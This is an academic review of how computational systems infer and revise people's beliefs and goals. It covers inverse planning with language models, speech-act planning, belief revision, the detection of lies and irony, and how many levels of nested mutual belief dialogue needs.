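
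### Using language models to fill in the possibilities

The Carol example provides short lists of goals and beliefs, along with all the probabilities. A real observer has to come up with these. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that people must think of the alternative actions before they can reason about why someone chose one of them, and that tests of inverse planning usually skip this step. It addresses this by using one language-model component to propose alternatives and another to evaluate them.

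Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automate more of the process in *AutoToM*. Given a story and a question, a language model extracts the events, selects the attitudes to consider, lists a few possible values for each, and estimates the conditional probabilities. The program then combines the estimates by Bayes' rule. It starts with the latest event and as few attitudes as possible. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another attitude, such as a goal, and if the answer is still too uncertain, it adds an earlier event.

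In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM first models only the state of the roses, Kavya's observations and her beliefs, which gives a probability of 0.5 that she believes the roses are fresh. It then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the action is evidence that Kavya thinks they are fresh.

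Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, with GPT-4o as its language model. AutoToM answered 81% correctly on average, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 83% for a version in which people had chosen the attitudes to consider. The gain over GPT-4o alone was largest on questions about long descriptions of people searching for things at home, where accuracy rose from 44% to 76%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may well be smaller with a current one.

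AutoToM uses a score that rewards certainty and penalises extra attitudes to decide when to stop. It can therefore stop with high confidence in a wrong answer if the language model leaves out the true explanation or estimates a probability badly. Zhang and colleagues report errors of both kinds, as well as cases where the program misses a relevant attitude.

Earlier combinations of language models and inverse planning were narrower. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), two of them, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume household settings where people look for objects and have beliefs about the objects' locations. More recently, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applied the combination to a robot that builds something with a person whose target it can't see. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, given how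 the construction looks from the person's side. It then compares the predictions with what the person actually did.

Language models can also try to recognise goals directly. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a problem in which somebody puts block A on block S and then block C on A. The model correctly chooses the goal that matches this stack. In another case, the model sees only one action and gives every goal the same score, which is reasonable if the action fits all the goals equally well. A planner could check whether it does.

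### A neural network with separate belief and desire channels

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to infer attitudes from movement. Their simulated pedestrians walk around a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to get food. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the destinations he believes are open. All of them are in fact open, so a pedestrian's only possible false beliefs are that some destinations are closed. For each trip, the simulator chooses a category, then a destination in it that the pedestrian believes is open, and then a route close to the shortest.

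The network receives ten of a pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent trips, and the first part of the current one. Its desire channel uses the earlier trips to estimate how much he likes each destination. Its belief channel compares the earlier trips with the recent ones to estimate which destinations he believes are open. If he used to visit a café often and has stopped, he may think it has closed. The last part of the network uses only these two estimates and the current path to predict his destination, so a researcher can change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes.

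The next table gives the percentage of correct predictions for pedestrians the network had seen in training, but with new patterns of false belief.

| Method | Half the path visible | Whole path visible |
|---|---|---|
| Past destinations only | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Network using the current path only | 25.8 | 42.5 |
| Network using current and earlier paths | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| The same, also trained to estimate beliefs and desires | 28.5 | 43.6 |
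| Network with separate channels | 34.4 | 51.9 |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 34.0 | 94.4 |

Halfway along the path, the network with separate channels does about as well as inverse planning, which has the advantage of a built-in rule that people take short routes. By the end of the path, inverse planning does much better, partly because the network averages over the whole path and so gives little weight to the endpoint.

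The belief channel is much weaker than the desire channel. It classifies 76% of beliefs correctly, but no pedestrian thinks that more than five of the 24 destinations are closed, so always predicting "open" would be correct at least 79% of the time. A better measure is the F1 score for beliefs that a destination is closed, which combines the share of these beliefs that the network identifies with the share of its "closed" predictions that are correct. The network scores 33%, compared with zero for always predicting "open". When Doering and colleagues removed the belief channel, the accuracy of the predicted destinations changed by less than one percentage point.

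Changing the channels by hand gave similar results. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with a desire for a different category, the probability of going somewhere in that category rose by about 34 percentage points on average. When they set the belief channel to represent a belief that his destination was closed, the probability of going there fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. After they accounted for repeated trips by the same people, only the drop for new pedestrians was clearly significant.

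They also gave the simulated pedestrian himself the changed belief or desire and checked where he then went. Depending on the test, the network's first choice was right 6% to 22% of the time, and its first five choices included the correct destination 33% to 47% of the time, compared with 21% for five random choices.

These results depend on labels that only a simulator can provide, since nobody has a list of which cafés real pedestrians believe are open. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as people changing their route only after a closure is announced. The simulator also makes the inference easier than in real life. A real person who stops going to a café may think it has closed or may no longer like the coffee, but the simulated pedestrians' preferences never change. Their beliefs also stay the same throughout a trip, so no pedestrian finds a café closed and changes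 their mind. All the beliefs are first-order, so the network could represent Ann's belief about the drawer, but not Ben's belief about what Ann believes.

### When many explanations fit

One objection to inverse planning is that behaviour never determines a single combination of beliefs and goals. Baker and colleagues accept this in their 2011 paper and give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he tried anyway. If he was carrying a book due back the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

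Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, has made the objection precise. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour doesn't determine rewards. First, any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to everything. Second, doubling all the rewards doesn't change what the agent should do. Third, quite different sets of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes. These problems arise even without trying to infer the agent's beliefs. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), the field has no known method for inferring an agent's whole mental state from its behaviour alone.

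One reply is that observers have other information, which they can express as priors. Suppose the observer had known that Carol was locked out and put the probability that she wanted the key at 0.9 instead of 0.5. After her walk to the drawer, that probability would be 0.83 instead of 0.36. For beliefs, the best source of priors is often what the agent has seen. If Carol watched Ben put the key on the shelf, she almost certainly doesn't believe it is in the drawer. But a wrong prior does the most damage when the behaviour is ambiguous, because that is when priors matter most.

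Another reply is to keep watching, but more of the same behaviour may not help. Suppose the telephone interrupts Carol every time she sets off for the drawer, and she always sets off again. Three of the four combinations predict this equally well, so however often she does it, the probability that she wants the key only approaches one third.

A change in the situation is far more informative. Suppose somebody moves the pen to a table while Carol watches. She now has a 0.9 probability of going where she thinks she will find what she wants, and a 0.05 probability of going to each of the other two places. If she still walks to the drawer, the probability that she wants the key rises from 0.36 to 0.90, and the probability that she believes the key is in the drawer rises to 0.94.

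In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well an observer can predict an agent's actions in a new environment from its behaviour alone. They assume that the agent acts on a model of the world, which the observer has to infer.

The observer can also ask Carol what she wants. An honest answer would settle her goal and, if she wants the key, make her belief fairly clear too. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines a person's actions with their stated preferences, and uses methods that rely on only one of the two as baselines. Asking works less well between opponents. If Ben asks Ann where she thinks the key is, she may wonder why he wants to know, and if she saw him move it, she has good reason to say that it is in the drawer.

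## Revising nested attitudes during conversation

When Ben asks Ann about the key, his question changes her beliefs about him, and her answer then changes his beliefs about what she believes, or about what she wants him to believe. A program that takes part in conversation needs rules for such changes. It can get them by treating an utterance as an action with preconditions and effects, like opening a drawer.

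### Speech acts as planned actions

In lectures published in 1962, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people perform actions such as warning, promising and requesting by speaking. Researchers call these actions speech acts, and Austin distinguished them from their effects. If Ben tells Ann that the key is in the drawer, he has made a statement whether or not she believes it, but he has convinced her only if she does.

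Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, put this distinction into a form that a planning program could use. The preconditions and effects of their speech acts are attitudes:

| Act | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | B(Speaker, p) | B(Hearer, B(Speaker, p)) |
| Convince | B(Hearer, B(Speaker, p)) | B(Hearer, p) |

The speaker must also want to perform the act of informing. A program that wants a hearer to believe p works backwards through the table. It has to convince the hearer, which requires the hearer to believe first that the program believes p. To produce that belief, the program has to inform the hearer, which it can do only if it believes p. The definitions don't need to mention that the hearer doesn't believe p yet, because a planner never plans to achieve something it thinks is already true.

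The definition of convincing is crude, since it implies that people believe whatever they think somebody else believes. Cohen and Perrault say a better definition would include the speaker's reasons. They note in a footnote that the current one lets liars convince themselves. If Ben lies to Ann about the drawer and she seems to believe him, he thinks she believes the lie, and according to the second row he can then come to believe it himself.

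Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, changed the account so that the hearer first recognises that the speaker wants him to know p, and then separately decides whether to believe it. Recognising what a speaker wants also helps with indirect requests. When a traveller asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?", a station clerk can reason that knowing the time is a precondition for telling it, so the traveller probably wants to be told. A parent putting a child on the train may ask the same question and want only a yes. Allen's program acted as a station clerk and handled short exchanges of this kind.

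A hearer can also learn from a speech act what the speaker took for granted. In Cohen and Perrault's example, a program wants to know where a key is. Tom knows, but the program can reach him only through John, so it says to John, "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is." Under their first definition of a request, the program could plan this only if it already believed that John thought Tom knew. That is too strict, because John may never have considered whether Tom knew. Cohen and Perrault therefore changed the definition and added that a hearer who recognises a speech act learns that the speaker believed its preconditions held. John can then infer from the request that the program thinks Tom knows.

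### One statement from both sides

Lee and Wilks make this side effect the main effect. They define 20 types of question, answer, request and statement by their preconditions alone. Two of the definitions are:

- **Inform**: B(Speaker, p) and G(Speaker, B(Hearer, p)).
- **Correct**: the same two preconditions, and B(Speaker, B(Hearer, not p)).

Two update rules then apply to every type of act. The speaker ascribes to the hearer the belief that each precondition holds, and the hearer ascribes each precondition to the speaker. Both rules use default ascription, so contrary evidence can block either ascription.

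In the car-buying example, the system tells John that the car is a wreck, with these results:

| Precondition | What the system now believes | What John now believes |
|---|---|---|
| The system believes it | B(System, B(John, B(System, wreck))) | B(John, B(System, wreck)) |
| The system wants John to believe it | B(System, B(John, G(System, B(John, wreck)))) | B(John, G(System, B(John, wreck))) |

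John's new beliefs are one order lower than the system's, because he ascribes the preconditions themselves and the system ascribes beliefs about them.

B(John, wreck) appears nowhere in the table. John has understood the system perfectly well, but he may suspect that it wants the car for somebody else. To believe the statement, he has to take a further step, which Lee and Wilks call accept-belief. It has three preconditions:

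1. B(John, B(System, wreck)): he believes that the system believes it.
2. He doesn't already believe the opposite.
3. He believes that the system is trustworthy.

Before it speaks, the system can simulate this step with its model of John. If John believes, in that model, that the system is a liar, the plan fails, and the system can look for a better one, such as getting a mechanic to tell him.

Taken literally, the second precondition of accept-belief prevents John from accepting a correction to any belief he actually holds. A speaker corrects him only if she thinks he believes the opposite of what she says, and if she is right, he can't accept it. He must first give up his old belief, and the operators that Lee and Wilks define don't include a step that makes him do so.

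### When a statement meets an existing belief

Raymond Perrault thought earlier theories paid too little attention to how people's attitudes after an utterance depend on their attitudes before it. Perrault's *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory* (1990) uses default rules, which apply unless something contradicts their conclusion. One default rule is that a person who states p believes p. Another is that a person who thinks somebody else believes p comes to believe it too. A further rule, which has no exceptions, is that people keep the beliefs they remember having.

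These rules stop liars from coming to believe their own lies. Suppose Ben tells Ann that the key is in the drawer but believes that it isn't. He keeps his original belief, which blocks the conclusion that he believes what he said. If Ann doesn't notice the lie, she ends up with the same beliefs she would have had if Ben had been honest.

Appelt and Konolige (1988), in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, found that Perrault's rules still fail for speakers with no opinion. Suppose Ben has no idea where the key is but says "in the drawer" to sound helpful. He expects Ann to believe him, so by the second default he comes to believe it too. He remembers only that he had no opinion a moment ago, which doesn't contradict having one now. A rule that ignorance persists would block this conclusion, but it would also prevent anyone from learning something by being told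 it. Accept-belief has a similar gap, since a system that bluffs and trusts the person it has fooled could come to believe its own bluff when that person repeats it.

Perrault's rule that agents keep their existing beliefs means that they never change their minds. If a designer makes that rule a default, like the rule for adopting a speaker's beliefs, a hearer who disagrees can consistently either keep her belief or adopt the speaker's, and the logic doesn't determine which.

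Appelt and Konolige's solution is to arrange the rules and evidence in ordered levels, so that conclusions at a stronger level block those at a weaker one. In their illustration, the rule that penguins don't fly is at a stronger level than the rule that birds fly, so the program concludes that a penguin doesn't fly. For speech acts, the strongest level contains firm evidence about the speaker and hearer, and the default effects of speaking come next. Ann then believes what Ben tells her unless the strongest level contains evidence that

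- she doesn't believe it,
- she thinks that he doesn't believe it, or
- she thinks that he isn't trying to make her believe it, for instance because he is testing a microphone.

The rule for the speaker is simpler. Ben comes to believe his own statement only if there is no evidence that he doesn't believe it. If he has no opinion, the strongest level records that he doesn't believe it, so he stays unconvinced, but Ann can still believe him.

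The level at which the designer places an existing belief determines whether it survives a correction. If John thinks the car is sound because a mechanic has checked it, that belief could go in the strongest level, where it blocks the system's correction. If he thinks so only because he likes the paint, it could go in a level weaker than the effects of speaking, where the correction blocks it. The system can therefore correct John, which accept-belief does not allow. But Appelt and Konolige deliberately leave open which beliefs belong at which level, so their theory can represent John as stubborn or gullible but does not predict which he will be.

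They use the same pattern for nested beliefs. To work out what Ben thinks Ann now believes, a program applies a copy of the rules one level further up. This assumes that everybody revises beliefs in the same way, which they call the simplest assumption. Their utterance-planning program GENESYS, which used the theory, would misjudge a hearer who was much harder to persuade than its rules implied.

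### Recording the grounds for a belief

When a system decides to give up a belief, it has to find out what else depended on that belief. Suppose the system thinks a car is a wreck because of an inspection report. It has told John, who trusted the system and accepted the statement. It has also assumed by default that Mary, who knows the car, thinks so too. Then the system discovers that the report was about a different car.

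The system should stop believing that the car is a wreck. It should also stop ascribing that belief to Mary, because it had only copied the belief from its own. But it should go on thinking that John believes the car is a wreck, since he heard it from a source he trusted and nobody has told him otherwise. The system therefore has a reason to speak to him again.

Truth-maintenance systems make this possible by recording what each conclusion depends on. Taylor uses an assumption-based version, which the computer scientist Johan de Kleer described in 1986. It can withdraw assumptions but never premises. Every other proposition has a label that lists the sets of assumptions it follows from. When the program finds a contradiction, it rules out a set of assumptions that led to the contradiction. Any conclusion with no other set in its label then loses its support.

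In the car example, the labels might be:

| Belief | Depends on |
|---|---|
| The car is a wreck | The report is about this car |
| Mary believes it is a wreck | The report is about this car, and Mary agrees with the system by default |
| John believes it is a wreck | John trusts the system |

When the assumption about the report fails, the first two beliefs lose their support and the third keeps it.

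The system now has no opinion about the car, trusts John, and thinks he believes the car is a wreck. Accept-belief would still let the system readopt its own mistaken belief from him as if it were fresh evidence. To prevent this, the system needs to record why John believes the car is a wreck, as well as why it ascribes that belief to him. If his only ground is what the system told him, anything it accepts from him on the subject should also depend on the report.

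Taylor works through a case from the route-guiding task, in which Doris has the route on her map and Fred does not. The program models Fred, whose map shows a swamp but no palm beach.

1. Doris says that the first part of the route goes left of the palm beach.
2. By default, people expect their landmarks to be on the other map as well. The program therefore assumes that Doris thinks Fred has a palm beach, and concludes that she thinks he can now place that part of the route.
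3. Fred says something that shows he hasn't understood. This gives the program a ground for the opposite conclusion, so it removes the assumption and the conclusion loses its support.
4. Doris may then explain where the palm beach is in relation to the swamp. That would be a new ground, and the conclusion would return.

The program still believes that Doris herself can place that part of the route. This belief rests on the premise that she has the route on her map, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about Fred's map.

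Taylor had built a working model of this kind by hand, and it ran fast enough for real-time dialogue. A planned compiler to generate such models from a full logical description was unfinished.

### Out-of-date beliefs and mistaken ones

The maps in this task never change, so if Fred changes his mind about his own map, he must have been wrong before. His beliefs about Doris can also go out of date, for example if he correctly thinks that she doesn't know where the swamp is and then tells her.

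The difference matters in the story about the key. Ben has moved the key and believes that Ann doesn't know where it is. He sees her rummage in the drawer and concludes that she is searching. Two things might then happen.

- In the version without the window, Ann looks up and sees the key on the shelf. Ben should now believe that she knows where it is. He should also go on believing that she didn't know before, and that she really was searching.
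- In the version with the window, a neighbour tells Ben that Ann watched him move the key. Ben should now believe that she has known all along. The rummaging was probably a pretence, and he should doubt anything she has said about the key since.

In both cases Ben ends up with the same belief about the present, B(Ben, B(Ann, shelf)). In the first, he learns that Ann has found something out, so he replaces one conclusion. In the second, he learns that his model of her was wrong, so he must also withdraw whatever he inferred from it. A program that stores only current beliefs can't distinguish the two cases. If a program also records that "Ann was searching" depends on "Ann did not see the move", it can keep "Ann was searching" in the first case and withdraw it in the second.

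Taylor's program has to let newer information about a partner replace older information. It can't store "Doris doesn't know where the swamp is" as a premise, because it can never withdraw a premise. Each time the program finds evidence that Doris lacks a belief, it adds an assumption numbered by when it was added. If other evidence supports the opposite conclusion, the program compares the numbers and prefers the conclusion that depends on the more recent evidence.

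This requires little bookkeeping, because the program doesn't need to attach a time to every level of every nested belief, as some earlier logics did. It works as long as reports arrive in the same order as the events they describe. Suppose Ben tells Ann at three o'clock where the key is, and at five a friend mentions that Ann didn't know where it was at noon. The friend's remark is newer evidence about an earlier time. If the program orders evidence only by when it arrived, it will wrongly conclude that Ann still doesn't know. A program that has to handle second-hand reports would need to record the time each one is about.

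### A lie, a mistake or an implied meaning

In most cases so far, the hearer could assume that speakers had the attitudes they expressed. Suppose Ben says, "The key is in the drawer," and Ann believes that it isn't. She can't simply assume that Ben meets the usual preconditions for asserting this, because he may not believe it.

Lee (1997), in *Belief ascription in mixed initiative dialogue*, describes how ViewGen distinguishes three explanations for a statement that seems false to the hearer. If the hearer has no evidence that the speaker disbelieves the statement, ViewGen can ascribe it to the speaker as a mistaken belief. If there is such evidence, the speaker may be lying. The speaker may also expect the hearer to see that the statement isn't meant literally, as with irony, but ViewGen considers this only after eliminating the other two explanations.

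Lee and Wilks's procedure for eliminating a lie relies on a belief that no liar can have. Somebody who hopes to deceive Ann must think that she doesn't know he disbelieves his own statement. If he thinks she does know, he can't be trying to deceive her. Applied to Ben's statement, the procedure gives these results:

| What Ann thinks about Ben | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| He believes the key is in the drawer | Carol moved the key while he was out | Mistake |
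| He disbelieves it, and thinks she doesn't know that | The key story with the window | Lie |
| He disbelieves it, and thinks she knows that | They have just watched the key fall down a drain | Implied meaning |

To reach the third conclusion, Ann needs the fourth-order belief B(Ann, B(Ben, B(Ann, B(Ben, not drawer)))). In the key story with the window, she believes the opposite, B(Ann, B(Ben, B(Ann, B(Ben, drawer)))), so she concludes that he is lying. She can also attribute to him the goal of having her think he is sincere, G(Ben, B(Ann, B(Ben, drawer))).

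Lee and Wilks's own example is about irony. The system tells Simon that it has just deleted a subdirectory, and Simon replies, "David will be happy." The system believes that deleting it will make David unhappy, and that Simon believes this too. It then reasons as follows:

1. If Simon is informing the system, he believes that David will be happy. But Simon has just heard about the deletion and knows what it means for David, so he must believe the opposite. He isn't mistaken.
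2. The system now takes Simon's view of the system. Simon knows that the system knows about the deletion. By default, he also assumes that it knows how David will feel, so he thinks that the system believes David will be unhappy. He can't expect it to believe him, so he isn't lying.
3. The system looks for a plan that connects the remark to a goal Simon might have. It finds that he wants it to realise that David will be unhappy, which is the opposite of what he said.

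The steps used to rule out a lie also provide most of the interpretation. However, the second step establishes only that Simon thinks the system expects David to be unhappy, while the definition requires Simon to think the system knows that *Simon* expects this. One more default ascription supplies the missing attitude here. The difference would matter if Simon were pretending not to know David.

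The procedure also needs a lot of prior information. If Ann only disbelieves the statement and doesn't know what Ben thinks, she can't tell an honest mistake from a lie. Lee and Wilks accept that this is usually the case, and that their definition of deception is too strict to cover most real lies.

Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, look instead for a speaker's motive for lying. In their example, a patient in an emergency department has a headache, says that he is allergic to Tylenol, and adds that Vicodin helped last time. A trusting doctor adds all this to her beliefs and notices a contradiction, because Vicodin contains the same painkiller as Tylenol. Vicodin also contains a narcotic, so the patient has a possible reason to lie.

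The contradiction and the motive together lead the doctor to move the patient's claims out of her own beliefs and into a nested model of what he wants her to believe. "The patient has a headache" becomes G(Patient, B(Doctor, headache)). She keeps her goal of treating him because it came from her job, not from anything he said. To make the same revision, a program needs a record of where each belief came from, which is another reason to store grounds.

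If the patient had named Advil and Motrin, the contradiction would be the same, since both contain ibuprofen. But neither is a narcotic, so the doctor could conclude that the patient had confused the names. Testing for a motive can lead the doctor to suspect an honest patient who is confused about Vicodin. It can also miss a lie when the doctor can't identify the motive, as in another of Bridewell and Isaac's cases, where a mother invents her daughter's illnesses. Bridewell and Isaac had designed this framework but not yet built it, so nobody knows how often it would lead to false accusations.

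### Asking and correcting

A hearer who can't decide between explanations can ask. Bridewell and Isaac describe a patient who says he is allergic to ibuprofen to avoid admitting that he has never heard of it. He has no belief about whether he is allergic, so he isn't mistaken, and he has nothing to gain except looking less ignorant. The doctor might check his records or ask a more pointed question, such as what happened the last time he took it.

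Participants sometimes disagree about the conversation itself. In *Abductive Explanation of Dialogue Misunderstandings*, McRoy and Hirst define a misunderstanding as a difference in what participants believe someone said or why they said it. Their theory uses default reasoning to produce utterances, and abduction (reasoning to the best explanation) to interpret them and repair misunderstandings.

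A dialogue system can leave harmless mistakes uncorrected. In a medical dialogue that Lee discusses, a patient says "stomach" when he means his whole abdomen, and later says that an inflamed appendix is never serious. ViewGen can interpret the first remark using a stereotype of how patients talk, and continue without correcting him. The belief about the appendix is dangerous, so the system pauses its diagnostic plan, tells the patient that the condition can become serious, and resumes the plan once it infers that he has accepted this.

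The wording of a correction also depends on what the hearer already believes. In *Multi-modal Belief Updates in Multi-Robot Human-Robot Dialogue Interactions*, Briggs and Scheutz imagine a human operator who asks a transport robot over the radio whether it is at a certain point. The transport robot says yes, but a flying robot at that point can't see it. If the operator knows where the flying robot is, the flying robot need only say "I do not see Transport 1" to correct the mistake. If the operator thinks the flying robot is somewhere else, that remark would seem irrelevant, so the flying robot also has to say that it is at the point in question.

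Briggs and Scheutz tested part of their design on two real robots, a flying robot and a transport, which updated their models of each other from radio traffic. The flying robot heard the operator send the transport to a place called alpha, and then received an order to follow the transport. When the operator asked where it was going, it answered that it was going to alpha with the transport, although nobody had told it its destination.

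Their update rule is much simpler than Appelt and Konolige's. The robots assume that nobody lies, believe everything they can infer from what they hear, and delete any earlier beliefs that conflict with it. That was enough for the test, where nobody said anything false. In the imagined case, the same rule would make the flying robot believe the transport and delete its conclusion that the transport wasn't there. It would have a reason to correct someone only if it noticed the conflict before updating its beliefs.

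## Mutual belief and limits on depth

When Lee and Wilks's system tells John that the car is a wreck, its update rules add a few nested beliefs and stop. Many theories of dialogue go further and hold that a successful statement produces mutual belief. For Ann, Ben and a proposition p, this means all of the following:

- B(Ann, p) and B(Ben, p)
- B(Ann, B(Ben, p)) and B(Ben, B(Ann, p))
- B(Ann, B(Ben, B(Ann, p))) and B(Ben, B(Ann, B(Ben, p)))
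- and so on, without end

A designer has to cut this list off somewhere or represent it in a shorter form, as with the endless table for the key story.

### The film at the Roxy

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued in 1972 that no fixed depth of nested beliefs is always enough. As Lee and Wilks summarise his argument, somebody can construct a dialogue that needs one more level than any given limit allows. Clark and Marshall construct such cases in a series of stories in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*. They write about knowledge, but the argument works the same way for belief.

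The Roxy cinema is showing a different Marx Brothers film every night. Ann wants to ask Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" The question works only if Bob can tell which film she means. That morning they read the early edition of the newspaper together, and it listed *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*.

| What happens next | Ann knows | What can still go wrong |
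|---|---|---|
| Ann sees the correction | The film is *Monkey Business* | Bob may think it is *Races* |
| Bob circles the correction, and Ann finds his circle without his knowing | Bob knows the film | Bob thinks she thinks it is *Races* |
| Ann marks the correction, and secretly watches Bob notice her mark | Bob knows that she knows | Bob thinks she thinks he thinks it is *Races* |
| Bob circles the correction and sees Ann notice his circle. She sees him watching in a mirror, but he doesn't realise | Bob knows that she knows that he knows | Bob thinks she thinks he thinks she thinks it is *Races* |

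In the third story, Ann and Bob both know the right film, and Bob knows that Ann knows it. But Bob may think that Ann believes he still expects *Races*, and so conclude that her question is about *Races*. Every condition that Ann has to check has a counterpart for Bob, and she has to be sure that his holds too, which gives her the next condition.

People choose phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" in a few seconds, so they can't be checking an endless series of conditions one at a time. They might check the first few and accept a small risk. Clark and Marshall agree that if the fourth-order condition holds, the rest probably do too, but they doubt that people normally work this way because the conditions are so hard to think about, especially those beyond the fourth. Children of six to eight also use such phrases properly much of the time, yet in one study at most half of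 the twelve-year-olds could describe a cartoon of two people thinking about each other's thoughts.

### Evidence from a shared event

Clark and Marshall answer that good evidence for one of the conditions is often good evidence for all of them. Suppose Ann and Bob are sitting at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention and can reason as she does. He can see the candle, so she concludes that he believes it is there. He can draw the same conclusion about her, so she also concludes that he believes that she believes it is there. She could derive each further level in the same way, so she doesn't need to work through them.

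They adapt a general rule from the philosopher David Lewis. Two people mutually know p if there is some state of affairs G such that:

1. Both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both that each has reason to believe that G holds.
3. G indicates to both that p.

Here G is the scene at the table, together with Ann's and Bob's assumptions about each other. Ann can store the single entry "Bob and I mutually know there is a candle" and derive a belief of any order from it when she needs one. If she and Bob had read the late edition together, she could have asked her question without hesitation.

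Weaker evidence requires stronger assumptions. If Ann only mentions a candle, she also has to assume that Bob understood her. If she relies on something that every educated American knows, she has to assume that they mutually know they are both educated Americans.

Ann can also be wrong about what she and Ben mutually believe, because she has access only to her own beliefs. In the version of the key story without the window, they watch the key go into the drawer together, and Ann correctly concludes that they mutually believe it is there. After Ben moves the key, she still thinks so, and she could not discover the mistake from anything she has seen.

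### How many levels the Map Task needs

A program also has to represent private beliefs that differ from previously mutual ones. Carletta (1991), in *A State-Based Representation for Belief Modelling in Dialogue*, calls a logic with unlimited nesting the most flexible way to do this, but says that the difficulty of running it is a major drawback. Taylor and Carletta (1994), in *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue*, used a simulation to work out how much nesting two cooperating agents need.

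Their agents perform the Map Task, the route-guiding exercise from Taylor's example, with one agent as the giver (Doris's part) and the other as the follower (Fred's). Most of their beliefs are about whether each agent can place a landmark or a section of the route on its own map. Each level in the program corresponds to an order of belief, and the number of levels is adjustable. If the program needs a belief beyond the limit, it extrapolates from the deepest two levels it has stored, assuming those are mutually known.

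An agent with one level has only its own beliefs. It can't represent that its partner doesn't know the route, so it has no reason to describe the route.

With two levels, the giver can ask, "Do you have the swamp?" and build her directions from landmarks that both maps contain. If she says that the first section runs between the palm beach and the swamp, and the follower's map has no swamp, he can help by asking where it is. To see that this would help, he has to recognise that she wants him to be able to place the section and thinks he can't yet. That is a third-order belief, but a two-level program gets it by extrapolation. The follower can't place the section, so the program assumes that the giver thinks he can't.

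The same shortcut fails a moment later, when the giver explains that the swamp is to the left of the waterfall and the follower can now place the section. A two-level program would assume that she already thinks he can place it, so he would have no reason to speak, and she might go on describing landmarks he no longer needs. With a third level, he can represent that she doesn't yet know he has understood, so he tells her that he has finished with the first section.

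A fourth level would let an agent be unsure about a third-order belief without becoming unsure about everything deeper. Taylor and Carletta give an example of a remark that would need this level: "I'm not sure you believe I have that palm beach." They find it hard to imagine how a speaker could suspect this without also suspecting that she had misunderstood. If she suspected that too, she could simply say that she has the palm beach.

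Some of the real maps have two identical landmarks, so the follower may accept "the swamp" while thinking of the wrong one. Taylor and Carletta propose that he create a new concept, "what my partner means by 'the swamp'", and link it to a landmark on his own map. If the directions stop making sense, he can break the link. They argue that this requires no further levels of nested belief, although they acknowledge that the concept's meaning includes a level of nesting. The limit on depth is therefore a little less strict than it looks, because some of the nesting has moved from the beliefs into the concepts.

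### One value for everything deeper

In the later model of the Map Task that Taylor describes, an agent distinguishes only three types of belief about any fact:

- its own belief
- its partner's belief
- a single value for everything from the third order up, called the residual mutual belief

If all three agree, the fact is mutually believed.

The deeper levels can share a value when agents cooperate, because the plan a cooperative speaker may want the hearer to recognise is the one she really has. On Grice's account, even a plain honest statement involves a fourth-order goal. But when Ann honestly tells Ben that the key is in the drawer, the content at every order is "in the drawer", so a program can store it once without losing information.

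The shared value becomes undefined when the agent has evidence that the beliefs it covers differ. In the key story, this takes three private events.

| Situation | Agent | Own belief | Partner's belief | Everything deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have watched the key go into the drawer | Either | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Ben moves the key while Ann is away | Ben | Shelf | Drawer | Drawer |
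| Ann secretly watches him move it | Ann | Shelf | Shelf | Drawer |
| Ben secretly notices her watching | Ben | Shelf | Shelf | Undefined |

In the last row, Ben thinks that Ann knows he believes the key is on the shelf, so his third-order belief is "shelf". But he also thinks that she thinks she has fooled him, so his fourth-order belief is "drawer", and a single value can't represent both beliefs.

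Taylor and Carletta's example has the same structure. Ann works at Ford and knows about a secret prototype of the Escort. Bob, an industrial spy, has found the prototype and discovered that Ann is involved with it. Ann watched his visit on a hidden camera. If Bob mentions "the new Escort", an agent with unlimited depth could work out that he must mean the one in the showroom, while an agent with three types of belief has to ask him. Taylor and Carletta consider this plausible for people who are cooperating, since asking takes less effort than the reasoning. The example is slightly odd as a case of cooperation, because an employee who has just watched a spy has good reason not to ask him.

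In the film stories, Ann's three values are *Monkey Business*, *Monkey Business* and *Races* when she finds Bob's red circle. When she secretly watches him notice her mark, the third value becomes undefined. It is also undefined in the mirror story and in every longer story in the series. Schiffer is right that there is always another case, but Ann can treat all of these cases alike by asking whether Bob knows that the film has changed. According to Taylor and Carletta, people in her position often do ask something like this.

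To use the scheme, a program has to distinguish public events from private ones. All three values should change to *Monkey Business* if Ann and Bob look at the correction together, but not if Ann watches Bob from behind a door. The scheme therefore depends on something like Clark and Marshall's account of shared events to decide when the third value may change.

### Depth in recorded conversations

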